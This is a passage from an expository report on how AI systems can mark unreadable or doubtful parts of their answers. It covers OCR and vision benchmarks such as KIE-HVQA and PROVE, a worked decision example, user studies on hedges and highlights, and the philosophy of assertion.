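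These are early results on invented documents that follow a few templates, and the models from different companies ran through different software. Real archives may also give less warning that something is missing. Even on these documents, describing what was missing was harder than acknowledging that something was. Llama 3.1 8B never presented an incomplete answer as complete, but its gap reports scored 0.35 on the deals and 0.38 on the audits, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for Claude Opus.

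## Marking what cannot be read or seen in an image

Editors of damaged inscriptions and papyri often have to publish texts that they can only partly read. In 1931, scholars meeting in Leiden agreed on a common set of signs for this, the Leiden conventions. Here is how an editor might print an invented Latin epitaph, which says that Julia lived for some number of years:

> IVLIA VIXIT AṆN[IS] X[..]

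| Sign | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Ṇ (dot below) | The letter is damaged, and the editor needed the context to read it as N |
| [IS] | These letters are lost, and the editor has restored them |
| [..] | Two characters are lost, and the editor has not restored them |

A reader who distrusts the restoration can ignore the letters in brackets and still use the rest. Even with the gap left unrestored, the reader can tell that the age has three numerals and begins with X, so Julia lived to at least 12.

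An editor would print the stained taxi fare as £1[.].50. If the payment and the change showed that the missing digit was 4, the editor could print £1[4].50. Readers would then know both the right digit and that it can't be seen, which they couldn't learn from a plain question mark.

### Training a model to leave out unreadable characters

*Seeing is Believing?* introduced KIE-HVQA, a test of this skill, in June 2025. KIE-HVQA has 400 test questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and invoices, and 2,000 training examples. The researchers located the characters of each answer in the image, then blurred or covered some of them. They used several models to judge whether each damaged character was still visible, so the labels partly reflect what models can read, although people also checked the results.

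The labels put each character in one of three classes:

- Legible: the model should copy the character.
- Partly obscured but recognisable to a person: the model should flag the character as damaged but still include it in the final answer.
- Unrecognisable: the model should leave the character out and put a space there.

The paper's example is the word "Beautiful". Six letters are clear, the "e" is partly covered, and the "t" and "i" are hidden, so the right answer is "Beau ful". An editor following the Leiden conventions would print "Bẹau[ti]ful", because the context makes the missing letters almost certain. The KIE-HVQA rule forbids that restoration, which seems too strict for an ordinary word but sensible for an identity number, whose missing digits can't be inferred from their neighbours.

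During training, the reward compares the model's output with the correct text in each category:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

reward = c₁ × similarity on unclear characters + c₂ × similarity on clear characters + c₃ × similarity of the final answer

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants, and another factor depends on counts of elements in the output.

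The final-answer term alone would be a poor guide to honesty. For the stained receipt, the correct output under these rules is "£1 .50", and other outputs would score as follows:

| Output | Similarity to "£1 .50" |
|---|---|
| £1 .50 | 1 |
| £14.50 | 0.83 |
| £1?.50 | 0.83 |
| £1.50 | 0.83 |
| No answer | 0 |

An invented digit, a question mark for an unclear character and a fare of £1.50 all get the same score. The separate term for unclear characters is meant to distinguish between them.

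The training had three steps:

1. GPT-4o turned images and their questions into written descriptions. DeepSeek-R1, which works only with text, then wrote out step-by-step reasoning from them.
2. The researchers paired this reasoning with the original images and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to imitate it.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model gave a group of answers to each question. The training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

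The results are similarity scores out of 100, averaged over three sets of documents:

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained 7B model, after imitation | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 | 52.20 |
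| Trained 7B model, after reinforcement learning | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The paper calls the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". But an answer with one invented digit can still score 83, so these scores aren't the percentage of answers without invented content.

Much of the lead probably also comes from the answer format, which only the 7B model was trained on. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which weak text recognition can't explain. On three ordinary text-reading tests, GPT-4o scored between 163 and 180 points, not far behind the trained model's 179 to 183. The untrained Qwen model would be a fairer comparison, but the paper lists identical scores for a small and a large version of it, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

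Rewarding all three categories seems to help. The model scored 44.15 on unclear characters when rewarded only for clear ones, and 54.06 when rewarded only for the final answer, both below the 57.25 it had reached by imitation. If these runs started from that model, the simpler rewards made it worse at handling damage.

### Newer models and other protocols

The commercial models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reused KIE-HVQA with different metrics. Its baseline model scored 59.67 on similarity without special training. That is higher than the specially trained model's 58.05, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Four training methods meant to make models more faithful to images all lowered the score, to between 40.57 and 47.39. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the test's prompts are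 long and full of instructions, which is another sign that KIE-HVQA measures more than honesty about damage.

Neither paper tested the leading models of 2026. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that those models still read damaged pages less well than clean ones. It uses PureDocBench, which has clean, digitally degraded and recaptured versions of each of 1,475 pages. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.99 on the clean pages and 75.27 on the recaptured ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 74.15 to 61.59. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models mark the parts of a page that they can't read.

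### Why a blank space is a weak mark

KIE-HVQA's blank space for an unreadable character is better than an invented character, but readers can easily miss it. "£1 .50" looks like a badly printed £1.50, and a blank at the end of an identity number is invisible. Software often removes extra spaces. A visible sign for each missing character avoids these problems and shows how many characters are missing.

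A separate legibility check might help a system place such signs. *TIQA* (2026) describes an experiment that degraded cropped images of text in six stages. A text-quality model's score mostly tracked reading errors better than the reading systems' own confidence did. The score applies to a whole crop, though, so it could show that a fare is hard to read but not which digit is hidden.

### Invented names behind a low error rate

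*When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 systems on 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The pages are black-and-white scans of microfilm, with heavy noise and overlapping marks. Historians and human rights investigators use such records to reconstruct what happened to particular people, so one wrong name can matter more than many punctuation errors.

The usual measure of transcription is the character error rate (CER), the number of edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the correct text. Four of the systems show how much the result depends on the kind of average:

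| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional character recogniser | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | Traditional character recogniser | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen is clearly the best by the median but worse than DocTR by the mean, because it does very well on most pages and fails badly on a few. For example, nine pages with a character error rate of 2% and one with 94% have a mean of about 11%. On some pages, models skipped large parts of the text or got stuck repeating the same characters, which at least shows up in the error rate.

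Small inventions hardly affect the character error rate (CER). In some of the study's examples, models replaced the names of people or countries with other names, mostly where the original was clearly legible. Changing "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" takes three edits, which adds only 0.15 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page. The altered text also reads naturally, so a proofreader without the original has no reason to question it.

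Models also added names to lists of people. Where a region contained no recoverable text, most of the models shown wrote plausible words, which differed between models. The prompt for models that accept free-form instructions had told them not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read it. This didn't work reliably, although a similar instruction nearly stopped gap-filling in Mohammadi's pilot with written reference material. Detecting that an image is unreadable may be harder for a model than detecting that a short text omits a topic. The Uruguayan study gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so their frequency is unknown.

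Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. Correcting spelling is an improvement in most settings, but an editor using the Leiden conventions would keep both misspellings and put any correction in a note, because the spelling may be evidence.

Errors can also spread beyond the characters that caused them. Lee and colleagues changed about 5% of the characters on otherwise clean pages. When they scrambled the letters inside some words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose to 7.3 times its usual level. The altered characters were legible, but if real damage has the same effect, a system that marks only damaged characters will miss errors in the surrounding text.

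CER can even be better for a wrong guess than for a mark. Suppose a person has transcribed a five-letter word that a model can't read. If the model writes "[ilegible]", which has ten characters, correcting it requires at least five edits, while correcting a wrong guess of five letters requires at most five. A developer who chooses a system by its average CER therefore has no reason to prefer one that marks the words it can't read.

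The Uruguayan study proposes scoring names, dates, identifiers and other key facts separately. This would reveal a swapped name but would not reward a model for marking a name it couldn't read. To do that, a test must also count the errors a model leaves unmarked and the correct readings it marks as doubtful, as with marked claims in text. The study also suggests combining several systems. Different models invented different words for the same unreadable region, so disagreement between them could show where a mark belongs, but errors they share would go undetected.

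### A map of where the evidence is

Many questions about images concern objects rather than written characters, and the mark in an answer to them can be a region of the picture. In *PROVE*, Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a photograph and a phrase, such as "person on left", and estimates which parts of the photograph the phrase describes. The system is a small network added to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match.

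PROVE divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 patches. For each patch, it predicts two numbers, α and β, which start at 1 and grow with the evidence for and against the patch being part of the object. It then computes

mean = α / (α + β)

vacuity = 2 / (α + β)

The mean estimates how much of the patch the object covers. Vacuity measures how little evidence there is either way. For example:

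| α | β | Mean | Vacuity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No evidence |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Good evidence that the object is here |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Good evidence that it is not |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Good evidence that it covers about half the patch |

A single relevance score of 0.5 would not distinguish the first row from the last.

To test whether vacuity rises with errors in location, Nautiyal and colleagues averaged it over the patches that PROVE assigned to the object. They sorted the test cases by this average into ten equal groups and measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, defined as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Overlap fell steadily from the most certain group to the least certain on all four test sets, including two from datasets that PROVE had not trained on. On photographs of people,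 discarding the least certain half of the cases raised the average overlap from about 62% to about 75%.

That shows discrimination, not calibration. A vacuity of 0.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of error, and the lowest possible value depends on a cap on α and β that the designers chose. Vacuity also tends to be high along the edges of objects, so someone looking at the raw map might see warnings around the outline of a clearly visible person.

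### When the object is not there

Older methods of this kind always highlight something, even when asked to find a "car" in a photograph without one. In the same case, PROVE's vacuity is high almost everywhere.

About 9% of PROVE's training phrases describe something that isn't in the photograph. For these phrases, Nautiyal and colleagues train all the patches to stay near α = β = 1, because strong evidence against the object in every patch would make an empty scene look just like the background around a real object. PROVE then reports an object as absent if no patch has accumulated much evidence for or against it.

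They set the threshold so that PROVE would keep at least 90% of the objects that were present in a validation set. The table shows the results on new photographs:

| Phrases about | AUROC for absence | Absent objects caught | Present objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.849 | 65.7% | 92.8% |
| Other objects | 0.813 | 66.9% | 86.9% |

PROVE still gives a location for about a third of the objects that aren't there. It also wrongly flags some that are. If 10 of 100 phrases about people describe someone absent, PROVE would flag about 13 phrases as absent, and only half of those flags would be right.

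A control with the same design and training on absent objects, but only one score per patch, had AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.789, so counting evidence separately helps only a little. Training on absent objects matters far more, since PROVE's AUROC fell to 0.56 and 0.57, close to chance, without it. The vision-language models that never answered "unknown" when the image was missing may have lacked similar training examples.

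### Knowing where to look and knowing the answer

PROVE estimates uncertainty about where something is, which can differ from uncertainty about what the answer is. With the taxi receipt, all four combinations are possible:

| | Answer clear | Answer unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Location clear | The fare is clean and printed once | A stain hides one digit of the fare |
| Location unclear | The fare appears twice, with the same amount | The photograph shows two receipts with different fares |

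For the stained receipt, a perfect map of "the fare" would show low vacuity because the fare is clearly present. This would not indicate confidence that the fare is "£14.50". PROVE doesn't answer questions or read text, so it can't estimate the uncertainty about the amount.

Models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Zou and colleagues give an example in which a model attends to the relevant part of a bill but misreads the printing date as 31 March 2073. Enlarging the regions a model attended to raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, from 49.3 to 58.1 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. Some of these errors therefore came from the model not properly using evidence that was in the image.

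Enlarging the stain would not make the hidden digit readable. The SIEVES selector scores the location of the evidence and the correctness of the answer separately, but it still makes one decision about the whole answer. A useful mark on the receipt needs both a box around the stain, to show the passenger where to look, and "£1?.50", to show which digit to check.

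## The argument for marking doubt instead of completing the answer

The case for marking the doubtful part of an answer rests on four premises:

1. The reader can use the parts of the answer separately.
2. The marks fall on the parts that are more likely to be wrong.
3. Readers act on the marks.
4. An unmarked error costs more than an open gap.

If all four hold, leaving the doubtful part open is better for the reader than completing the answer confidently, and also better than abstaining.

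### A worked example

Suppose the admissions assistant's answers about the degree, the English test and the grades have chances of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 of being right. Count +1 for a right part, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for one left open. An answered part that is right with probability p is then worth, on average,

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

That is 0.75 each for the degree and the English test, and −2 for the grades:

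| What the assistant does | Degree | English test | Grades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes everything | 0.75 | 0.75 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the grades open | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Leaves the English test open | 0.75 | 0 | −2 | −1.25 |
| Leaves one part open at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.33 | −0.33 |

Leaving the grades open works best because it applies Chow's rule to each part, and with these penalties a part is worth answering only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 0.8. Leaving the wrong part open is worse than completing everything, because the applicant loses a good answer and still gets the bad guess.

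Random marking does slightly better than completion, because the three parts together are worth less than nothing and dropping one helps on average. But it is worse than silence. If the assistant always leaves one part open and picks the grades with probability q, its average is

1.5q − 1.25(1 − q) = 2.75q − 1.25

which is above zero only if q is more than about 0.45. Picking at random gives 0.33. The marks don't have to be perfect, then, but they have to be clearly better than chance, and most of the argument's weight rests on that.

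The averages would be the same even if errors in the three parts tended to occur together, but they do depend on each part having its own value.

### Parts that only work together

A phone number with one digit missing is useless for making a call. Suppose the three parts were blocks of digits in one phone number, which scores +1 if every block is right and −4 if any block is wrong. The probability that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40, or about 0.36, so completing the number scores about −2.2 on average. Leaving one block open scores 0, the same as abstaining.

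Marking the doubt still shows the reader what to look up. Somebody missing one digit of a phone number has only ten candidates to check against a directory, which is easier than starting with no number. Similarly, the applicant can't decide whether to apply until she knows about the grades, since the other two answers won't get her in if the university requires 75%, but she has one question for the admissions office instead of three.

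A gap can also make other parts of an answer doubtful. In Tallam's example of the deal with a restricted memo, the correct gap report lists the recommendation itself among the affected claims. An answer that recommended going ahead and separately noted a missing memo would mark too little, because everything that depends on the memo is in doubt.

### Marks in the wrong place

Models' stated confidence tracks their errors only weakly, so a system that relies on it will often mark doubt in the wrong places. The problem is smaller when the doubt arises because a short text omits a topic, since in Mohammadi's pilot a single instruction almost entirely stopped two models from filling such gaps.

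*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested how much the placement of marks matters to the people who use them. Thirty programmers corrected faulty Python code from Codex, an early code-writing model made by OpenAI. Each did three tasks, with a limit of ten minutes per task:

- One task had no highlights.
- One had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694.
- One had highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code.

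The two kinds of highlight covered almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters over the three tasks. The table gives the averages:

| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

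The programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with highlights on improbable tokens. The differences in passed tests could be due to chance.

Many of the highlights based on token probability fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the model could have continued in several ways. The highlights missed obvious mistakes, such as an "end" keyword, which Python doesn't have. One participant ignored all the highlights because there were so many that they became noise.

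Highlighting affected the programmers' edits much less when it marked improbable tokens than when it marked tokens likely to be edited. They kept 76.8% of the improbable tokens without highlights and 73.9% with them. For the tokens likely to be edited, highlighting lowered the share they kept from 53.5% to 35.3%. Readers may therefore partly protect themselves from bad marks by ignoring them, but they then also miss any good marks among them.

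The highlights on likely edits came from people who had already corrected the same code, so the results suggest what nearly ideal marks could achieve. No system has such marks for a new answer. Even these highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness, and some participants complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete, add or rewrite something. A note such as "The second digit is under a stain" avoids that problem because it gives the reason for the mark and suggests what to check.

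### Whether readers act on the marks

The largest of these experiments on hedges is by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), who had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them correct. For two of these groups, the researchers added hedges to a randomly chosen half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

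| Group | Agreed with the AI | Own final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. In both groups, people reported relying on the AI's answer less often when it had a hedge.

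This is good evidence that readers respond to hedges, but not that they benefit from well-placed ones, because the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to improve their answers. Random marking does better than completion in the worked example for the same reason. People without the AI did at least as well as any other group, and 93% of them reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

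Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested hedges that did carry information. Their 301 participants read a model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities. In the first experiment, participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table shows how well each source of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as AUROC:

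| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models thus had usable information about their errors that did not appear in their text. Longer explanations also made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

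In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In these cases, the readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

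However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the internet. A mark is therefore most useful to someone who can find the answer another way, such as the applicant, who can write to the admissions office.

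How strongly readers react depends on the exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductions:

| Introduction to the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
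| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages all come in steps of four points, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may mean little. The difference between "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I would answer it's" is far too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample, although neither phrase expresses any certainty.

### Finer marks and less checking

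The studies so far put a hedge on a whole answer or highlighted code. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared marks of different sizes on the same text. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. The participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw no marks, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

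- a single uncertainty score, which the model stated for its whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker for those with a lower token probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Own final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

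None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, with no sign that this happened only when the AI was right. Localised marks can therefore increase reliance on an answer instead of making readers more careful.

The diagram, by contrast, reduced checking. The estimated chance that a participant clicked a link fell from 56% without marks to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. But the remaining checking was better aimed, since people with the diagram searched the web about half as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Without marks, search rates did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without outside sources.

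The study doesn't show that the size of the marked pieces alone caused these effects. The scores for the whole answer and for the steps came from what the model stated, while the shading came from token probabilities, and the three displays looked very different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that these differences reflect how such systems work in practice. They also kept the models' poor confidence estimates instead of selecting good ones, so the experiment tested the kind of marks users currently get, which were often overconfident about wrong answers. Accuracy may have failed to improve more because of where the marks fell than because people can't use them.

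Better presentation seems to help people check efficiently. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the uncertain passages of a long answer into a ranked list of things to inspect, each with background for judging it and options for what to do next. In a study of 18 people who used both U-Lens and ordinary confidence cues, U-Lens made checking more efficient, improved how people divided their effort and reduced their perceived workload. The study is small, but the system addresses the programmers' complaint that they didn't know what to do about a highlight.

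### What readers infer about unmarked text

A reader who sees one marked claim among ten may assume somebody has checked the other nine. Zhang and colleagues warn that SpanUQ could mislead readers this way, especially because it misses errors a model repeats every time. They advise designers to say that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness, and to avoid visual signs that suggest verification.

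The best-known evidence for this worry comes from news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one condition, six of the false headlines had the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants in that condition rated the labelled headlines somewhat less accurate than a control group did, but rated the unlabelled ones, including the other six false ones, somewhat more accurate.

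Pennycook and colleagues also show that perfectly rational readers would do this. Here is a simplified version of their reasoning for an AI answer. Suppose a share a of the claims is right, the reader believes that the system marks a share d of the wrong ones, and the system never marks a right one. The reader should then think that an unmarked claim is right with probability

P(right | unmarked) = a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − d))

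If 80% of all claims are right and the system marks half of the errors, 89% of the unmarked claims are right, so some extra trust in unmarked claims is justified. The harm comes from overestimating how many errors the system marks. A reader who believes it marks 90% of them will expect about 2% of the unmarked claims to be wrong, when 11% are.

In a second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share, and added "TRUE" labels to some of the true headlines. This slightly reversed the extra trust in unlabelled headlines, because readers could now see that those headlines had not been checked. An AI answer could do the same by giving the source of each supported claim. The applicant would then see that the degree and the English requirement come from the reference material, and that a sentence without a source has no such backing.

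Headlines come from many publishers, though, while the claims in an AI answer all come from one system, so a mark on one claim might make readers more suspicious of the rest. Kim and colleagues' results contain some evidence of this. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who never saw hedges reached the right answer 33.0% of the time. The rate was 43.6% for people who saw first-person hedges on other answers and 32.8% for those who saw impersonal ones. Neither comparison suggests that hedging some answers made people trust the others more.

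The programming study's apparently opposite result probably comes from which tokens the comparison includes. When the highlights marked likely edits, programmers kept 87.1% of the tokens without a highlight. When there were no highlights, they kept 79.3% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed changing. The study's other figures imply that programmers without highlights also kept about 87% of the remaining tokens.

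The same study had a more worrying result on one task, where deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests but left the code wrong in a rare case. About as many people made this mistake with the highlight as without it, but those with the highlight submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5. With only three people in one condition and two in the other, this is just a hint that a mark can end the search for errors too early.

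### When a marked guess is better than a gap

In the worked example, the penalty for a wrong part is four times the reward for a right one. That ratio may suit a question about an application fee or a visa, but not a pub quiz. If the penalty is only 0.5, guessing the third part is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, so completing the answer is better than leaving that part open. With a 0.40 chance of being right, guessing is better whenever the penalty is less than two-thirds of the reward.

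A system can also give its best guess and mark it as uncertain, which helps when checking a suggestion is easier than finding the answer. Someone trying to remember a film can confirm a suggested title in seconds but might never find it without the suggestion. Suppose checking subtracts 0.1 from the answer's value and always reveals an error. The marked guess is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, even with the original penalty of 4.

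That assumes everybody checks. If a share r of readers ignores the mark and acts on the guess, its average value is

0.3(1 − r) − 2r = 0.3 − 2.3r

which is above zero only if r is less than about 13%. The wording could decide this. If readers behaved as in *Relying on the Unreliable*, "I'm not sure, maybe it's" would keep reliance well below that limit, at 4%, while "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" would exceed it, at 16%.

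A gap doesn't have this weakness, because nobody can act on a missing digit. A passenger who receives "£1?.50" can't enter it in an expense form without noticing the problem, whereas "£14.50 (second digit uncertain)" is easy to copy without the warning. A guess at the digit also has only a 0.1 chance of being right, so even a reader who always checked would gain nothing from it on average if checking took the same effort.

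Sometimes the reader has to decide at once and can't check anything. If the model leaves a gap, the reader has to guess, and may guess worse than the model would, as participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did when they overrode it. The best answer for such a reader is the model's guess with an honest statement of how likely it is to be right.

The user studies don't settle how often it is better to leave part of an answer open than to fill it with a marked guess, because none of them compared the two. Kim, Steyvers, Villavicencio and their colleagues all marked uncertainty in complete answers, as did the programming study.

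### What an unqualified assertion implies

Philosophers of language have a separate reason for marking doubt. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Timothy Williamson (2000) argues that the one rule governing assertion is to assert something only if you know it. On this view, a person who flatly says "An average of 70% is enough" represents herself as knowing that it is.

Ordinary conversation supports this. People naturally answer a flat statement with "How do you know?", although the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. "An average of 70% is enough, but I don't know whether it is" sounds contradictory, even though both halves could be true. Williamson also argues that, before hearing the result of a draw with a million tickets, one shouldn't flatly tell somebody that her ticket has lost, though it almost certainly has.

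The lottery case shows that the rule is stricter than the threshold in the worked example, where any probability above 0.8 was enough. The rule also explains what is wrong with making an unsupported claim that happens to be true, since the assistant would still have misrepresented how much support it had.

Other philosophers think the rule is too strict. Jennifer Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because the scientific evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't believe what she says and so can't know it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong. Lackey proposes that a speaker needs only to say what it is reasonable for her to believe, and to say it at least partly for that reason. This version may suit language models better, since it depends on the evidence for a statement and not on whether the speaker believes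 it. The verdict on the grades is the same, because the reference material gives no reason to believe that 70% is enough.

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) examine how phrases such as "I think" and "probably" weaken the commitment of a plain statement. A speaker can reasonably say "An average of 70% is enough, I think, but I don't know" because the hedge withdraws the claim to know and leaves a weaker one.

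An open gap goes further by offering no answer to the doubtful part. But "My material doesn't cover grades" is also an unqualified claim. If the material does cover grades, the claim is false and the applicant may miss an available answer.

### Why a blanket disclaimer is not enough

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. The notice is true, but each sentence in an answer is still presented as something the system knows. David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain some errors. The preface is sensible, but a reader who opens the book at page 80 finds a plain statement with no sign of whether it is one of the errors.

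In the worked example, the chance that all three parts are right is only about 0.36, so "some of this may be wrong" is a fair warning. But even if the applicant believes it and knows that the parts have an average chance of 0.77 of being right, she may not know which parts are more reliable. In that case her best policy is to ignore all three and get 0, because a part is only worth using if its chance of being right is at least 0.8. If the answer had marked only the grades as doubtful, she would have got 1.5.

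Hedging every sentence has a similar effect. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people tend to average several probability words in one statement into a single middling probability. An answer full of "should", "probably" and "likely" may therefore leave the reader with about the same confidence in everything it says.

Readers learned from other people what plain statements imply, and they seem to apply the same habits to software. One of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Norms for human speakers are therefore relevant to AI answers, even if they don't bind the model itself. A language model may have no knowledge to represent and no intention to represent it, and perhaps nobody can sensibly blame it for saying something it shouldn't. But people can blame the company that deploys it for what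 its product leads them to believe.

Readers also look for a reason behind a hedge. Of the 186 people in Kim and colleagues' two hedging groups, 102 thought the AI had hedged because it couldn't answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was trying to seem more human or to avoid liability. People who think a hedge is legal caution have little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

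The wording affected how participants explained the AI's doubt. After "I'm not sure", 20.7% attributed it to the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% after "It's unclear". After the impersonal wording, they more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. When the reference material doesn't mention grades, the doubt comes from the evidence, so the impersonal wording describes the situation better. It reduced overall agreement with the AI less than the first-person wording did, but people who had seen first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. A sentence such as "My material doesn't cover grades" might avoid this trade-off by naming the missing evidence, but Kim and colleagues did not test such a hedge.
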